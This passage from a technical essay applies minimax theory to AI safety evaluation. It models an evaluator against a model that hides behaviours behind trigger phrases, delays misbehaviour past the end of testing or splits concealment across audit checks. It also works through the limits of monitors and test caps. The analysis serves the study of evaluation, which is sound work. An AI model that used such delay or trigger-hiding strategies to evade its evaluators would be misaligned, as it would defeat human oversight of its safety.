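Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, had already proved the same equivalence for games of finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, a number from statistical learning theory, measures how freely the tests can separate behaviours. It is the largest n for which the tests can produce all 2ⁿ possible patterns of catches and misses on a single set of n behaviours. If there is no largest n, the VC dimension is infinite.

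The larger number game has a VC dimension of only 1. For example, if one behaviour starts at step 5 and another at step 9, any test that catches the later one also catches the earlier one. A low VC dimension therefore does not rule out a gap.

An infinite VC dimension does not by itself create a gap either. Suppose a system has infinitely many modules, module n has n places where a flaw could be, and a test can check any set of places within one module. The tests can pick out all 2ⁿ subsets of the places in module n, so the VC dimension is infinite. But only finitely many tests catch any given flaw, whereas in a copy of the larger number game infinitely many tests catch each behaviour. The game therefore contains no such copy, and Holzman's theorem shows that it has a value, although the earlier theorem did not apply.

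Hanneke and colleagues needed their result for online learning, in which a program predicts labels one at a time and learns after each prediction whether it was right. In the game they studied, one player picks a rule from a class and the other picks a labelled example, trying to find one the rule gets wrong. If some method can learn the class with a limited number of mistakes, this game contains no copy of the larger number game, so it has a value. They also showed that, in games their theorem covers, each player can get arbitrarily close to the value by mixing finitely many pure strategies.

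A game can have a value that is useless to the evaluator. Hanneke and colleagues describe a game in which one player picks a natural number and the other tries to guess it. In the equivalent evaluation, the model hides a behaviour behind one of infinitely many trigger phrases and the evaluator tries a single phrase. A model that chooses uniformly at random among N phrases escapes with probability at least 1 − 1/N. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the value of the game, measured as the evaluator's chance of finding the behaviour, is 0.

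The evaluator can guarantee nothing in either this game or the larger number game, but the two differ in how much it would gain from learning the probabilities the model uses to choose its strategy. Knowing them would barely help the evaluator against a well-hidden trigger, but would raise its chance of success to nearly 1 against a delayed start.

### Finding a copy in a proposed evaluation

One can look for a copy of the larger number game by trying to build one. The construction starts with a behaviour and a test that catches it, then adds a behaviour that evades this test, a single test that catches both behaviours, a behaviour that evades both tests, and so on. Each new strategy has to beat all the other side's earlier ones. If this can continue for ever, the tests and behaviours form a copy. Holzman uses this construction in one of the proofs. A long run of red-team attacks and patches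 does not establish that the game contains a copy, because the sequence has to be endless, but the evaluator needs a reason to think that the run must stop.

Holzman also gives four conditions, any one of which rules out a copy. Each allows finitely many exceptions.

| Condition that rules out a copy | The larger number game |
|---|---|
| Each test misses only finitely many behaviours | Each test misses infinitely many |
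| No test catches more than some fixed number of behaviours | A test of i steps catches i starting points, and i has no limit |
| No behaviour evades more than some fixed number of tests | A behaviour that starts at step j evades j − 1 tests, and j has no limit |
| Only finitely many tests catch each behaviour | Infinitely many tests catch each behaviour |

The trigger game satisfies the second condition because each test catches one behaviour. It no longer does if the evaluator may try any finite number of phrases in one test. The tests that try the first phrase, the first two, the first three, and so on then produce a copy of the larger number game.

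The same thing happens whenever an evaluator can combine any finite number of tests without penalty, every behaviour has a test that catches it, and no finite combination catches every behaviour. Suppose the evaluator draws a combination at random from a list and catches each behaviour with probability at least c > 0. It could then drop the least likely combinations, with total probability below c, and keep only finitely many. For each behaviour, at least one remaining combination would still catch it, so running them all would catch every behaviour, which contradicts the assumption that no finite combination does. The lower value is therefore 0. If the evaluator knows the model's odds over a list of behaviours, it can combine tests for the most likely ones and succeed with probability as close to 1 as it likes, so the upper value is 1.

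When tests combine freely, the evaluator has either a finite set of tests that catches everything or no guarantee at all, unless it can draw from a continuum, as in Kuhn's spot-check game.

Random errors in the tests do not remove the problem. Holzman reports that Hanneke extended the theorem to games with any bounded payoffs. In the extended theorem, a copy of the larger number game is a triangular table in which every payoff on the winning side of the diagonal exceeds every payoff on the losing side by at least some fixed margin. Suppose long enough tests catch a behaviour with probability at least 0.9 and shorter ones catch it by luck with probability at most 0.1. The lower value is then at most 0.1 and the upper value at least 0.9, so the gap between them is at least 0.8.

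### Adding an infinite test

If the evaluator also has a test that catches every behaviour, however late it starts, the evaluator can use that test, and the game has value 1. Permanent monitoring might be such a test if it stops the behaviour before any harm occurs. A proof about the system that covers every future step might be another.

An imperfect permanent monitor gives the evaluator a guarantee but doesn't close the gap. Suppose the monitor catches any behaviour with probability 0.8, while finite tests always catch behaviour that starts before they end. The evaluator can guarantee 0.8 but no more, because the model can start late enough to make the finite tests useless. An evaluator that knew the probability of each start time could still choose a finite test long enough to catch the behaviour almost every time, so the upper value remains 1 and the gap is 0.2. For a safety case that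 needs only a uniform guarantee, 0.8 may be enough.

Giving the model an extra strategy can also restore a value. In Holzman's example, the model may choose infinity, which beats every number the evaluator can name, and the value is 0. A behaviour that starts only after testing ends, however long testing lasts, would have the same effect.

Holzman has a more general version of the repair for games where each side has countably many strategies, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It concerns endless sequences of tests in which each test catches everything the previous one caught and more. If, for every such sequence, some single test catches everything the whole sequence catches, the game has a value and the evaluator has an optimal strategy. The condition must also hold for sequences of weakened tests, which catch only part of what some real test catches.

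An example of Holzman's, restated in terms of delays, shows why weakened tests matter. Suppose there are two kinds of delayed behaviour, and a test of length n covers every starting step up to n for one kind but only step n for the other. No test catches everything that another catches, so there is no sequence of ever stronger tests. The evaluator still can guarantee nothing, because a late enough start of either kind escapes almost every test. If it knew the model's odds, it could concentrate on the likelier kind and succeed about half the time. An evaluator that looked only for ever stronger tests would miss this gap of 1/2.

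### Discounting late harm

In the larger number game, a late failure is as bad as an early one. If late harm matters less, the model gains less by waiting. Suppose the evaluator's loss is 0.9ʲ from a behaviour that escapes the test and starts at step j, and zero from a behaviour that the test catches. After a 50-step test, the largest possible loss comes from a behaviour that starts at step 51, and is 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.005. The evaluator can bring this loss as close to zero as it likes by running a longer test. Since the evaluator's payoff is never positive, the game has the value 0. In Hanneke's extension, a copy of the larger number game needs a fixed margin between catching and missing a behaviour. Here that difference approaches zero as the starting step grows, so there is no such margin.

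The length of test required depends on how the harm builds up and how quickly it is discounted. If the behaviour does harm of 0.9ᵏ at every step k from its start onwards, the total is ten times as large as for a one-off harm. A 50-step test then limits the loss only to about 0.046, and lowering the limit to 0.005 takes 22 more steps. With a one-off harm but a discount factor of 0.999, the evaluator needs a test of about 5,300 steps to reach the same limit.

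Discounting is reasonable if, for example, the operator has a 10% chance of retiring the system at each step, since a behaviour that would start late may never start. It is hard to justify if the system gains access and responsibility over time. If the potential harm grows by 20% per step and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted harm still grows by 8% per step, and the worst-case loss has no limit.

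The discount must also apply to the evaluator's loss. An impatient model may well start early, but relying on its impatience requires knowing the model's payoffs. Even with a justified discount, the guarantee is about expected harm, and the chance of catching the behaviour may still be close to zero.

### Finitely additive strategies

Another proposed repair changes the rules of probability. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probability that any one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The evaluator's chance of naming t or more must therefore shrink to zero as t grows. Finitely additive probabilities need to add up only over finite lists, so a strategy can give every integer a probability of 0 and the set of all integers a probability of 1. A number drawn this way exceeds any given number with probability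 1.

*Zero-sum games with charges* (Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, 2017) shows that when both players use such strategies in the larger number game, the expected payoff is ambiguous. For any fixed number the evaluator names, the model's number is larger with probability 1, so averaging over the model's draw first gives a payoff of 0. Averaging over the evaluator's draw first gives 1, by the same reasoning with the roles reversed. The order of averaging makes no difference with ordinary probabilities and bounded payoffs, but here it determines the payoff. *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that the player whose draw is averaged first has the advantage.

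Fixing an order of calculation gives the game a value, but that value depends on the order chosen. Flesch and colleagues proved that in any game with bounded payoffs and countably many strategies on each side, one order yields the ordinary lower value and the other the ordinary upper value. They also consider a pessimistic player, who assumes the worst expected payoff compatible with the two strategies. A pessimistic evaluator can guarantee exactly the ordinary lower value, so an evaluator that wants a worst-case guarantee gains nothing from the new strategies. It also could not carry them out, because any real device that draws a whole number gives the possible results ordinary probabilities.

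Some authors choose a convention that treats the players alike. Kadane and colleagues combine the two orders symmetrically. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies*, adds a particular finitely additive probability to the rules and limits the players to strategies for which the order does not matter. With a symmetric choice, Wald's version, in which a win scores 1 and a loss −1, has value 0. But Capraro also shows that there are infinitely many possible choices and that the players have to agree on one before they start. Symmetry is a natural requirement for a parlour game, but an evaluator and a model have not agreed on a choice, and nothing makes their positions symmetric.

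Khan and colleagues proved that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies, in the sense that no player gains by switching to a single pure strategy. In Wald's version, however, every payoff from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff. Only −1, 0 and 1 remain if the equilibria must be limits of equilibria in ever larger finite games. Khan and colleagues interpret these as cases in which one player is better at naming large integers, or both are equally good. In the evaluation, the outcome then depends on whether the evaluator can keep testing for longer than the model can delay, which the infinite game does not specify.

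## Discontinuous payoffs and the Sion-Wolfe game

In many evaluations, a tiny change in score can change the verdict. If the pass mark is 70%, a system passes with 70.0% and fails with 69.9%, although the two scores reflect almost the same behaviour. Under winner-takes-all rules, a player who is barely ahead gets the whole prize. The payoff jumps at the pass mark or at a tie, so theorems that assume a continuous payoff do not apply.

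A game can have a minimax value even if its payoffs are discontinuous. Suppose the evaluator chooses an effort x from 0 to 1, the model chooses a level of concealment y from 0 to 1, and the evaluator's payoff is 1 if x is higher, −1 if y is higher and 0 for a tie. Either player can avoid losing by choosing 1, so the value is 0. If the rules excluded 1, this would be the larger number game again, because there is always a higher number that is still below 1. Including 1 gives the game a value because 1 is at least as good a choice as the numbers that approach it. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game on the same interval in which 1/2 is a worse choice than the numbers just below it.

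### The game as an audit

An evaluator divides one unit of effort between two checks, putting x on check 1 and 1 − x on check 2. The model divides one unit of concealment the same way, with y on check 1 and 1 − y on check 2. The model also has a head start of 1/2 on check 2, perhaps because that part of the system is harder to inspect. The evaluator is ahead on check 1 if x > y, and on check 2 if 1 − x > 1 − y + 1/2, which simplifies to y > x + 1/2, so it can never be ahead on both.

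| Result of the audit | Condition | Evaluator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead on either check | y < x or y > x + 1/2 | 1 |
| Tied on one check and behind on the other | y = x or y = x + 1/2 | 0 |
| Behind on both checks | x < y < x + 1/2 | −1 |

Colonel Blotto games are named after a commander who divides troops among battlefields. In *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) describe the Sion–Wolfe game as a Blotto game with two battlefields and a head start, and take it as evidence that games of practical interest can lack a value.

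Without randomising, the evaluator can guarantee a payoff of 0 by putting everything on check 1. If it knew y, it could always get a payoff of 1 by choosing x = 0 when y = 1 and x = 1 otherwise. Randomising reduces this gap of 1 but does not eliminate it.

Suppose the evaluator plays 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. Its average payoff is at least 1/3 whatever the model does.

| Model's choice | x = 0 | x = 1/2 | x = 1 | Average |
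|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| y between 0 and 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| y = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| y between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| y = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

No mixed strategy guarantees the evaluator more than 1/3. Let m be the probability that the evaluator chooses a number below 1/2. If m is at most 1/3, the model can play y = 1. The evaluator then gets a positive payoff only when x is below 1/2, so its average payoff is at most 1/3. If m is more than 1/3, the model can play a number below 1/2 but close enough to it that the evaluator's number is smaller than the model's with probability at least 1/3. The evaluator then gets −1 at least a third of the time and at most 1 otherwise, so its average payoff is again at most 1/3. The lower value is therefore 1/3.

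The model can hold the evaluator to 3/7 by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

| Evaluator's choice | y = 1/4 | y = 1/2 | y = 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| x between 0 and 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| x = 1/4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2/7 |
| x between 1/4 and 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| x = 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| x between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/7 |
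| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |

The model cannot do better than this either. Let b be the probability that it plays exactly 1, and a the probability that it plays a number below 1/2. If b is at most 4/7, the evaluator can play x = 1, which wins unless y = 1 and so earns at least 3/7. If b is more than 4/7 and a is at most 1/7, the evaluator can play x = 0, which earns at least b − a, and this is more than 3/7. If b is more than 4/7 and a is more than 1/7, the evaluator can play a number just below 1/2, which wins on check 2 against y = 1 and on check 1 against almost everything the model plays below 1/2. It wins with probability above 5/7 and so earns more than 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

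The upper value is therefore 3/7 and the gap is 2/21, or about 0.095. The evaluator gets 1/3 if it has to commit to its odds first and 3/7 if the model does.

### What goes wrong at 1/2

In both arguments the decisive reply was a number just below 1/2. If both players choose numbers below 1/2, the evaluator cannot be ahead on check 2, so whoever chooses the larger number wins. The audit therefore contains a copy of the larger number game, played on a sequence that approaches 1/2, such as 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, and so on. If the players could use only numbers below 1/2, the lower value would be −1 and the upper value 1. Allowing the remaining strategies shrinks that gap from 2 to 2/21.

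The interval does contain the limit, 1/2, but either player can do worse at 1/2 than just below it. Suppose the model plays y = 1. An evaluator just below 1/2 is ahead on check 2 and gets 1, but at exactly 1/2 it ties and gets 0. This drop violates upper semicontinuity in the evaluator's strategy. If the evaluator instead plays x = 0, a model just below 1/2 is ahead on both checks and holds the evaluator to −1, but at exactly 1/2 it ties on check 2 and the payoff rises to 0. This rise violates lower semicontinuity in the model's strategy. Each player wants to be closer to 1/2 than the other without reaching it.

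A gap of 2/21 also rules out good approximate equilibria, since at least one player can always gain half the gap (1/21, or about 0.048) or more by changing strategy alone. When both players use the odds in the tables, the average payoff is 1/3. The model cannot improve on that, but the evaluator could get 3/7 by always playing check 1. Suppose the model keeps its odds but the evaluator plays check 0 a third of the time and check 1 the rest, which also guarantees 1/3. The payoff is then 3/7, and the evaluator cannot improve on it, but the model could cut it to 1/3. If the evaluator tosses a coin to choose between the table odds and this second strategy, each player can gain at most 1/21, and no pair of strategies does better. A training run set to stop only when neither side could gain more than 0.04 would therefore never stop.

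A zero-sum game that does have a value has an approximate equilibrium for every error greater than zero, however small. Aspect and Ewerhart cite Stef Tijs for this result.

### Changing the rules

Several changes to the audit give it a value, but the values range from 0 to 1.

| Change | Value |
|---|---|
| Every tie counts as a win for the evaluator | 1 |
| Every tie counts as a win for the model | 0 |
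| The payoff at x = 1, y = 0 becomes 0 | 1/3 |
| The head start is slightly more than 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The head start is slightly less than 1/2 | 1/2 |

If one player wins every tie, the payoff is semicontinuous in that player's strategy. Fan's theorem requires this for only one player, so the game has a value. If the evaluator wins ties, the value is 1, because the evaluator can always choose check 1, where the model cannot get ahead of it. If the model wins ties, the value is 0. The evaluator can guarantee 0 by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model can hold it to 0 by choosing 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

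Counting ties against the evaluator is a cautious way to analyse an audit whose real tie rule is unclear, because it never overstates the evaluator's payoff. In this game, however, it reduces the payoff the evaluator can guarantee from 1/3 to 0, even though the game has no value under the original rule. Counting ties in the evaluator's favour would raise the guarantee to 1, but this is justified only if the checks expose a model that exactly matches the evaluator's effort.

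*A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game* (Boudreau and Schwartz, 2019) changes the payoff at a single point. When the evaluator puts everything on check 1 and the model puts everything on check 2, so that x = 1 and y = 0, the evaluator gets 0 instead of 1. With this change, if both players choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, neither gains by switching strategies. Every evaluator choice earns 1/3 on average against this model strategy, whereas x = 1 would have earned 2/3 under the original rule.

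Boudreau and Schwartz call the corner a hiding spot, a point where one player can escape the other's attempts to secure its payoff. They point to the same feature in a voting game, where two corners would have to change. They hope such spots will make it easy to recognise games without equilibria, but they have no general test. In the audit, scoring the corner as a draw also has no natural justification, because the corner is the evaluator's most lopsided win on check 1 and an evaluator would be odd to adopt such a rule. The example does show that a game with a value and a game without one can differ at a single point, so inspecting the general shape of a payoff will not tell them apart.

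Aspect and Ewerhart varied the head start. The value is 1/3 for any head start above 1/2 and below 1, and 1/2 for any between 1/3 and 1/2. Within this range, the audit lacks a value only when the head start is exactly 1/2. Even if no real head start is exactly 1/2, an evaluator that knows only that the head start is close to 1/2 cannot tell whether the game is worth 1/3 or 1/2 to it. It can still guarantee itself at least 1/3 for every head start between 0 and 1, including 1/2, by playing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.

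### Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

Economists are particularly interested in discontinuous games because payoffs in auctions and price competition jump at ties, yet many of these games have equilibria. Their theorems show that equilibria exist under conditions weaker than semicontinuity. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium in mixed strategies implies a value, so these theorems also apply to zero-sum evaluations.

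Dasgupta and Maskin (1982), in *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games, 1*, allow payoffs to jump along curves such as y = x. They require that the players' total payoff never jumps down, which is always true in a zero-sum game. They also require, roughly, that a player can always shift its own strategy slightly, up or down or by some fixed mixture of the two, without losing much. The audit fails the second requirement at 1, where a player can only shift down. If both players put everything on check 1, they tie. If either player then moves a little to check 2, that player falls behind on check 1, gains nothing on check 2, and loses 1.

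Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, introduced a more general condition called better-reply security. Whenever the players' strategies approach a pair that is not an equilibrium and their payoffs approach some limit, the condition requires that some player have a reply that earns strictly more than their limiting payoff, even if the opponent then deviates slightly from that pair. To get an equilibrium in mixed strategies, one applies the condition to the mixed strategies themselves.

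For zero-sum games the condition follows from a simpler one, payoff security, which means that a player can protect almost all of its current payoff against small deviations by the opponent, switching strategy if necessary. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) shows that the Sion-Wolfe game is payoff secure in pure strategies but not in mixed ones. Checking a proposed evaluation one pure strategy at a time can therefore miss a failure of payoff security in mixed strategies.

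The model can have a safe reply to each of two evaluator strategies, one that doesn't lose if the evaluator shifts slightly, but no safe reply to a mixture of them. Suppose the model plays y = 1, which ties against both x = 1/2 and x = 1. If the evaluator might drop slightly below 1/2, the model can switch to y = 3/4, which wins against every x near 1/2. Against x = 1, it can stay at y = 1. Now suppose the evaluator plays 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The model can hold the evaluator's average payoff to 0 with y = 1. But if the evaluator lowers its 1/2 very slightly, y = 1 concedes 1/3, and no other strategy that the model fixes in advance does better against every such small shift. For example, y = 3/4 wins against the lowered x but loses to x = 1, so it also concedes 1/3 on average.

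*Uniform payoff security and Nash equilibrium in compact games* (Monteiro and Page, 2007) gives a condition that can be checked in pure strategies and does carry over to mixed ones. For each strategy, a player must have a single substitute that does almost as well against every strategy of the opponent, even after the opponent deviates slightly. A zero-sum game with bounded payoffs and compact strategy sets has a mixed-strategy equilibrium if both players satisfy this condition. The audit doesn't satisfy it, because the model has no such substitute for y = 1. If the model stays at 1, a small change in x from 1/2 can lower its payoff, and any lower y loses to x = 1.

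Boudreau and Schwartz use this condition to explain their repair, writing that changing the corner makes the game uniformly payoff secure. Their equilibrium is correct, but this explanation is mistaken. The new payoff affects only y = 0, so the model still has no safe substitute for y = 1. Their game has an equilibrium without uniform payoff security, which shows that the condition is not necessary, though it is sufficient. An evaluation that fails the condition may still have a value, but the evaluator would have to find it by other means.

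Leo Simon and William Zame developed another approach, in which the solution of the game determines the tie rule. *A Unified Approach to Equilibrium Existence in Discontinuous Strategic Games* (Bich and Laraki, 2012) connects this approach to Reny's condition. An evaluator that writes the rules of its own test could adopt the tie rule that the solution requires, but it has no such choice if the tie rule describes what a check can physically detect.

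### Parthasarathy's theorem and noisy pass marks

In 1970 T. Parthasarathy proved that a game on the unit square has a value if one player must draw its number from a probability density, which gives no single number a positive probability, while the other may use any mixed strategy. The payoff must be bounded and continuous except along finitely many continuous curves. The Sion-Wolfe game meets these conditions, since its payoff jumps only along the lines y = x and y = x + 1/2, so it has a value under this restriction.

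The theorem does not determine the restored value, which in the audit depends on which player is restricted. If the evaluator must use a density, the value is 0. The evaluator can guarantee 0 by drawing x uniformly, because it is behind on both checks only when x lies between y − 1/2 and y, which happens at most half the time. The model can hold it to 0 by playing 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, since 1/2 beats every x below 1/2 and 1 beats every x between 1/2 and 1. If the model must use a density, the value is 1, because the evaluator can play x = 1 and the model will almost surely play something lower. In this game, restricting a player to densities has the same effect as awarding every tie to the other player.

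An evaluator that blurs its effort therefore gets a game with a value, but the payoff it can guarantee falls from 1/3 to 0. Its original strategy relied on sometimes playing exactly 1, which ties with a model that puts all its concealment on check 1. The blurred strategy has a density, so it plays exactly 1 with probability zero.

Adding noise to the pass mark is different because it changes the rules for both players. Suppose a test draws its pass mark uniformly between 65% and 75%. A system that scores 69.9% passes 49% of the time and one that scores 70% passes 50% of the time, so the jump is gone. If random error smooths every jump in the payoff this way, the expected payoff is continuous. If the range of strategies is also compact, Glicksberg's theorem gives the game a value and each player an optimal strategy, without restricting either player.

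Suppose each check in the audit makes an independent error, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, when comparing effort with concealment. The game then has value 2/5, which lies between the lower and upper values of the game without errors. The evaluator can guarantee 2/5 by playing 0 and 0.4 with probability 1/5 each and 1 with probability 3/5. The model can hold the evaluator to 2/5 by playing 0.45 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5. Noise in the checks therefore improves the evaluator's guarantee, unlike noise in the evaluator's own effort.

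The value stays at 2/5 for any smaller error range from −w to w, but the strategy that guarantees it becomes harder to carry out. The evaluator's middle choice has to be 1/2 − w. If w is 0.001, that is 0.499, and an evaluator that plays 0.5 instead guarantees itself only 1/5, less than the 1/3 it could get by playing only 0 and 1. A very small amount of noise restores the value in theory, but the evaluator can benefit only if it can control its effort more finely than the noise.

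The noise also has to be part of the test, and the model must not see it before acting, because a model that learns the pass mark in advance faces an ordinary fixed mark. Small random slips in the players' own choices cannot replace this noise. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* points out that a game that satisfies Reny's condition can stop satisfying it once such slips are added.

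Noise does not give the larger-number game a value, where the range of strategies is unlimited. Even when noise does give a game a value, it may make the test worse. If the evaluator draws the pass mark uniformly between 65% and 75%, a system that scores 66% passes one time in ten, whereas it would always fail with a fixed mark of 70%.

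## Whether finite systems escape the problem

Every game without a value in the last two sections had infinitely many strategies, but real systems have finitely many. A computer has finite memory, a prompt has a maximum length, and an evaluator has limited hours to divide between checks. By von Neumann's theorem, any game between such players has a value, however sharply its payoffs jump. A 1958 theorem by J. E. L. Peck, which Aspect and Ewerhart use, implies that a game with bounded payoffs has a value even if only one player has finitely many pure strategies. One could conclude that safety arguments can ignore games without a value.

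The minimax theorem applies to real systems. But it gives each finite game its own value, so an evaluator still has to know which finite game it is playing and how to play it.

### The Sion-Wolfe audit on a grid

In the Sion-Wolfe audit, where the evaluator and the model each split one unit between two checks, the lower value is 1/3 and the upper value is 3/7. Suppose both players have to choose whole percentages, so that x and y are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The value is then 2/5, as Aspect and Ewerhart proved, and only three choices on each side matter.

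| Evaluator's payoff | y = 0.49 | y = 0.5 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 0.49 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each player picks its first two choices with probability 1/5 each and its third with probability 3/5. Making the grid finer does not change the value, as long as the number of steps is even and at least four.

The evaluator's strategy is much less stable than the value. If the model can choose 0.495 and the evaluator keeps the same probabilities, the model is ahead on both checks whenever the evaluator plays x = 0 or x = 0.49. The evaluator's average payoff then falls from 2/5 to 1/5, less than the 1/3 it could have guaranteed by playing only 0 and 1.

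With an odd number of steps, the value also depends on the tie rule. If each player's unit is divided into 101 equal parts, no two choices differ by exactly 1/2, so the players can never tie on check 2. The differences y − x closest to 1/2 are 50/101 and 51/101, and keeping ties possible in the finite game requires deciding which of these counts as a tie. Aspect and Ewerhart solved four versions of the game. The values of these versions hold for every odd number of steps from five upwards, with the two differences closest to 1/2 changing to match the number of steps.

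| Evaluator's payoff when y − x = 50/101 | Evaluator's payoff when y − x = 51/101 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (original rule) | 1 (original rule) | 3/7 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last value is higher than the upper value of the infinite game because this tie rule changes the game in the evaluator's favour. The evaluator ties at a difference of 50/101 and wins at 51/101, as it would if the model's head start on check 2 were 50/101 instead of 1/2. An audit with a head start slightly below 1/2 has the value 1/2 even without a grid. Aspect and Ewerhart show that the excess here comes entirely from the altered rule, not from the grid. The rule differs from the original only when y − x is between 50/101 and 1/2. That range shrinks as the number of steps increases, but the value stays at 1/2.

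If the payoff rule stays the same, a finite game's value remains between 1/3 and 3/7 when both players can still play the strategies that guarantee those bounds in the original game. A strategy that guarantees the evaluator at least 1/3 against every model choice also does so against the choices on a grid, so the finite value is at least 1/3 if the evaluator can still play it. Similarly, the finite value is at most 3/7 if the model can still play a strategy that holds the evaluator to that amount.

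The value's position within the interval depends on which player can get closer to 1/2 from below. If only the evaluator must use a grid with an even number of steps, the value is 1/3, and if only the model must, it is 3/7. Khan and colleagues found the same dependence when both players use fine grids. If the two grids are identical, the value is 2/5, but if the model's grid has a point closer to 1/2, the value is 1/3. They conclude that a game on a continuum is not fully specified until someone states which large finite sets the continuum represents. To rely on 2/5, an evaluator therefore needs evidence about its own precision and about how finely the model can divide its concealment.

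### Caps on tests and delays

The larger number game is even more sensitive to the way it is made finite. Suppose a test can run for at most N steps and the model has to start misbehaving by step M. If N is at least M, the evaluator can run the longest test and catch any misbehaviour, so the value is 1. If M is larger than N, the model can wait until step M, which no test reaches, and the value is 0. With N at 1,000, raising M from 1,000 to 1,001 lowers the value from 1 to 0, and the drop is just as large if N and M are in the billions.

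Finite memory limits how long the model can wait, but the limit is too high to help. An eight-byte counter can count about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, and an evaluator that ran a million steps per second would need about 580,000 years to test them all. The system's service life is a more useful cap, since a behaviour that would start after the operator retires the system does no harm. To get a value of 1 this way, the evaluator has to test for as many steps as the system will be in service, and the operator has to retire it on time. If there is a 10% chance that the operator will extend the service life beyond the number of steps tested, there is a 10% chance that the evaluator is playing the game with value 0.

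A test that does not depend on the caps makes the outcome less extreme. In the earlier example, the evaluator could choose a permanent monitor that catches any behaviour with probability 0.8. The value is then 1 when N is at least M and 0.8 when M is larger. The evaluator can guarantee 0.8 without knowing which cap is larger, and this was also the lower value of the infinite game.

A cap can also make a strategy optimal only because it is the last one available. *TANSTAAFE* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which each player names heads, tails or a positive integer. If both name heads or tails, the evaluator gains 1 when they match and loses 1 when they differ. If either names an integer, the evaluator's payoff is its own score minus the model's, where an integer n scores n/(2(n + 1)), which rises towards 1/2, and heads or tails scores 0.

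If N is the largest integer allowed, the only equilibrium is for both players to name N. If the rules then allow N + 1, naming it does strictly better than naming N, whatever the opponent does. Without a cap, every integer is worse than the next one, so every capped equilibrium uses a move that is strictly worse than another in the uncapped game.

Whitmeyer proved that any method has this problem if it solves every game with bounded payoffs and meets a minimal condition for equilibrium in zero-sum games. Such a method cannot always disregard the whole set of strategies that are strictly worse than some alternative. The problem does little practical harm in this example, because the uncapped game has the value 0 and naming a large integer nearly guarantees it. In the delay game, however, a test that is optimal under one cap can be worthless under the next.

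### Finding a good mixture

Even when the caps are certain, the evaluator may be unable to find its optimal strategy. It could instead use one of Lipton and Young's short lists, with about ln(n)/(2ε²) tests for n model strategies and an error of ε. If each model strategy takes 1,000 bits to specify, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, and about 34,700 tests are enough for an error of 0.1. But if a strategy can be any setting of a billion 16-bit weights, the formula gives about 550 billion tests for the same error.

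These figures are for payoffs between 0 and 1, since ε is a fraction of the range from the lowest payoff to the highest. If the loss from a missed flaw can be as high as a million and the evaluator wants an error of at most 1, ε is one in a million. The formula then gives about 7 trillion tests, even for a model with a million strategies. That many tests is always enough, but a particular game may need far fewer.

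Lipton and Young's proof also doesn't supply the list, because it draws the tests from an optimal mixture that the evaluator would first have to know. Linear programming can find an optimal mixture for a game written out as a table, in time that grows moderately with the table's size. A table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ columns is far too large to write out, but a short program may be able to compute any single entry. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, studies games described by such programs.

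Computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the game's description. Fortnow and colleagues credit the result to Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, and give another proof. They turn a logic circuit into a game in which one player bets on whether each wire carries a 1 or a 0, and the other picks one place to check that the bets are consistent. The first player can avoid an average loss exactly when the circuit outputs 1, so computing the game's value also gives the circuit's output. A short program can describe an exponentially large circuit, and solving the corresponding game is as hard as finding that circuit's output.

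Hidden moves appear to be part of the difficulty. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) explains that games of moderate length in which both players see every move correspond to the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The known links to exponential-time problems come from games in which players have imperfect information. An evaluator that keeps its tests secret is playing a game of imperfect information.

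An evaluator rarely needs the exact value, and estimating it to within a fixed error, such as 0.1, appears to be easier. Computing such an estimate is still at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find. Suppose a system has one fixed program, and the evaluator wins if it names an input that triggers a harmful output. The value is 1 if such an input exists and 0 otherwise. An evaluator with even a rough estimate of the value would therefore know whether such an input exists, and finding that out can require searching through an exponential number of possibilities.

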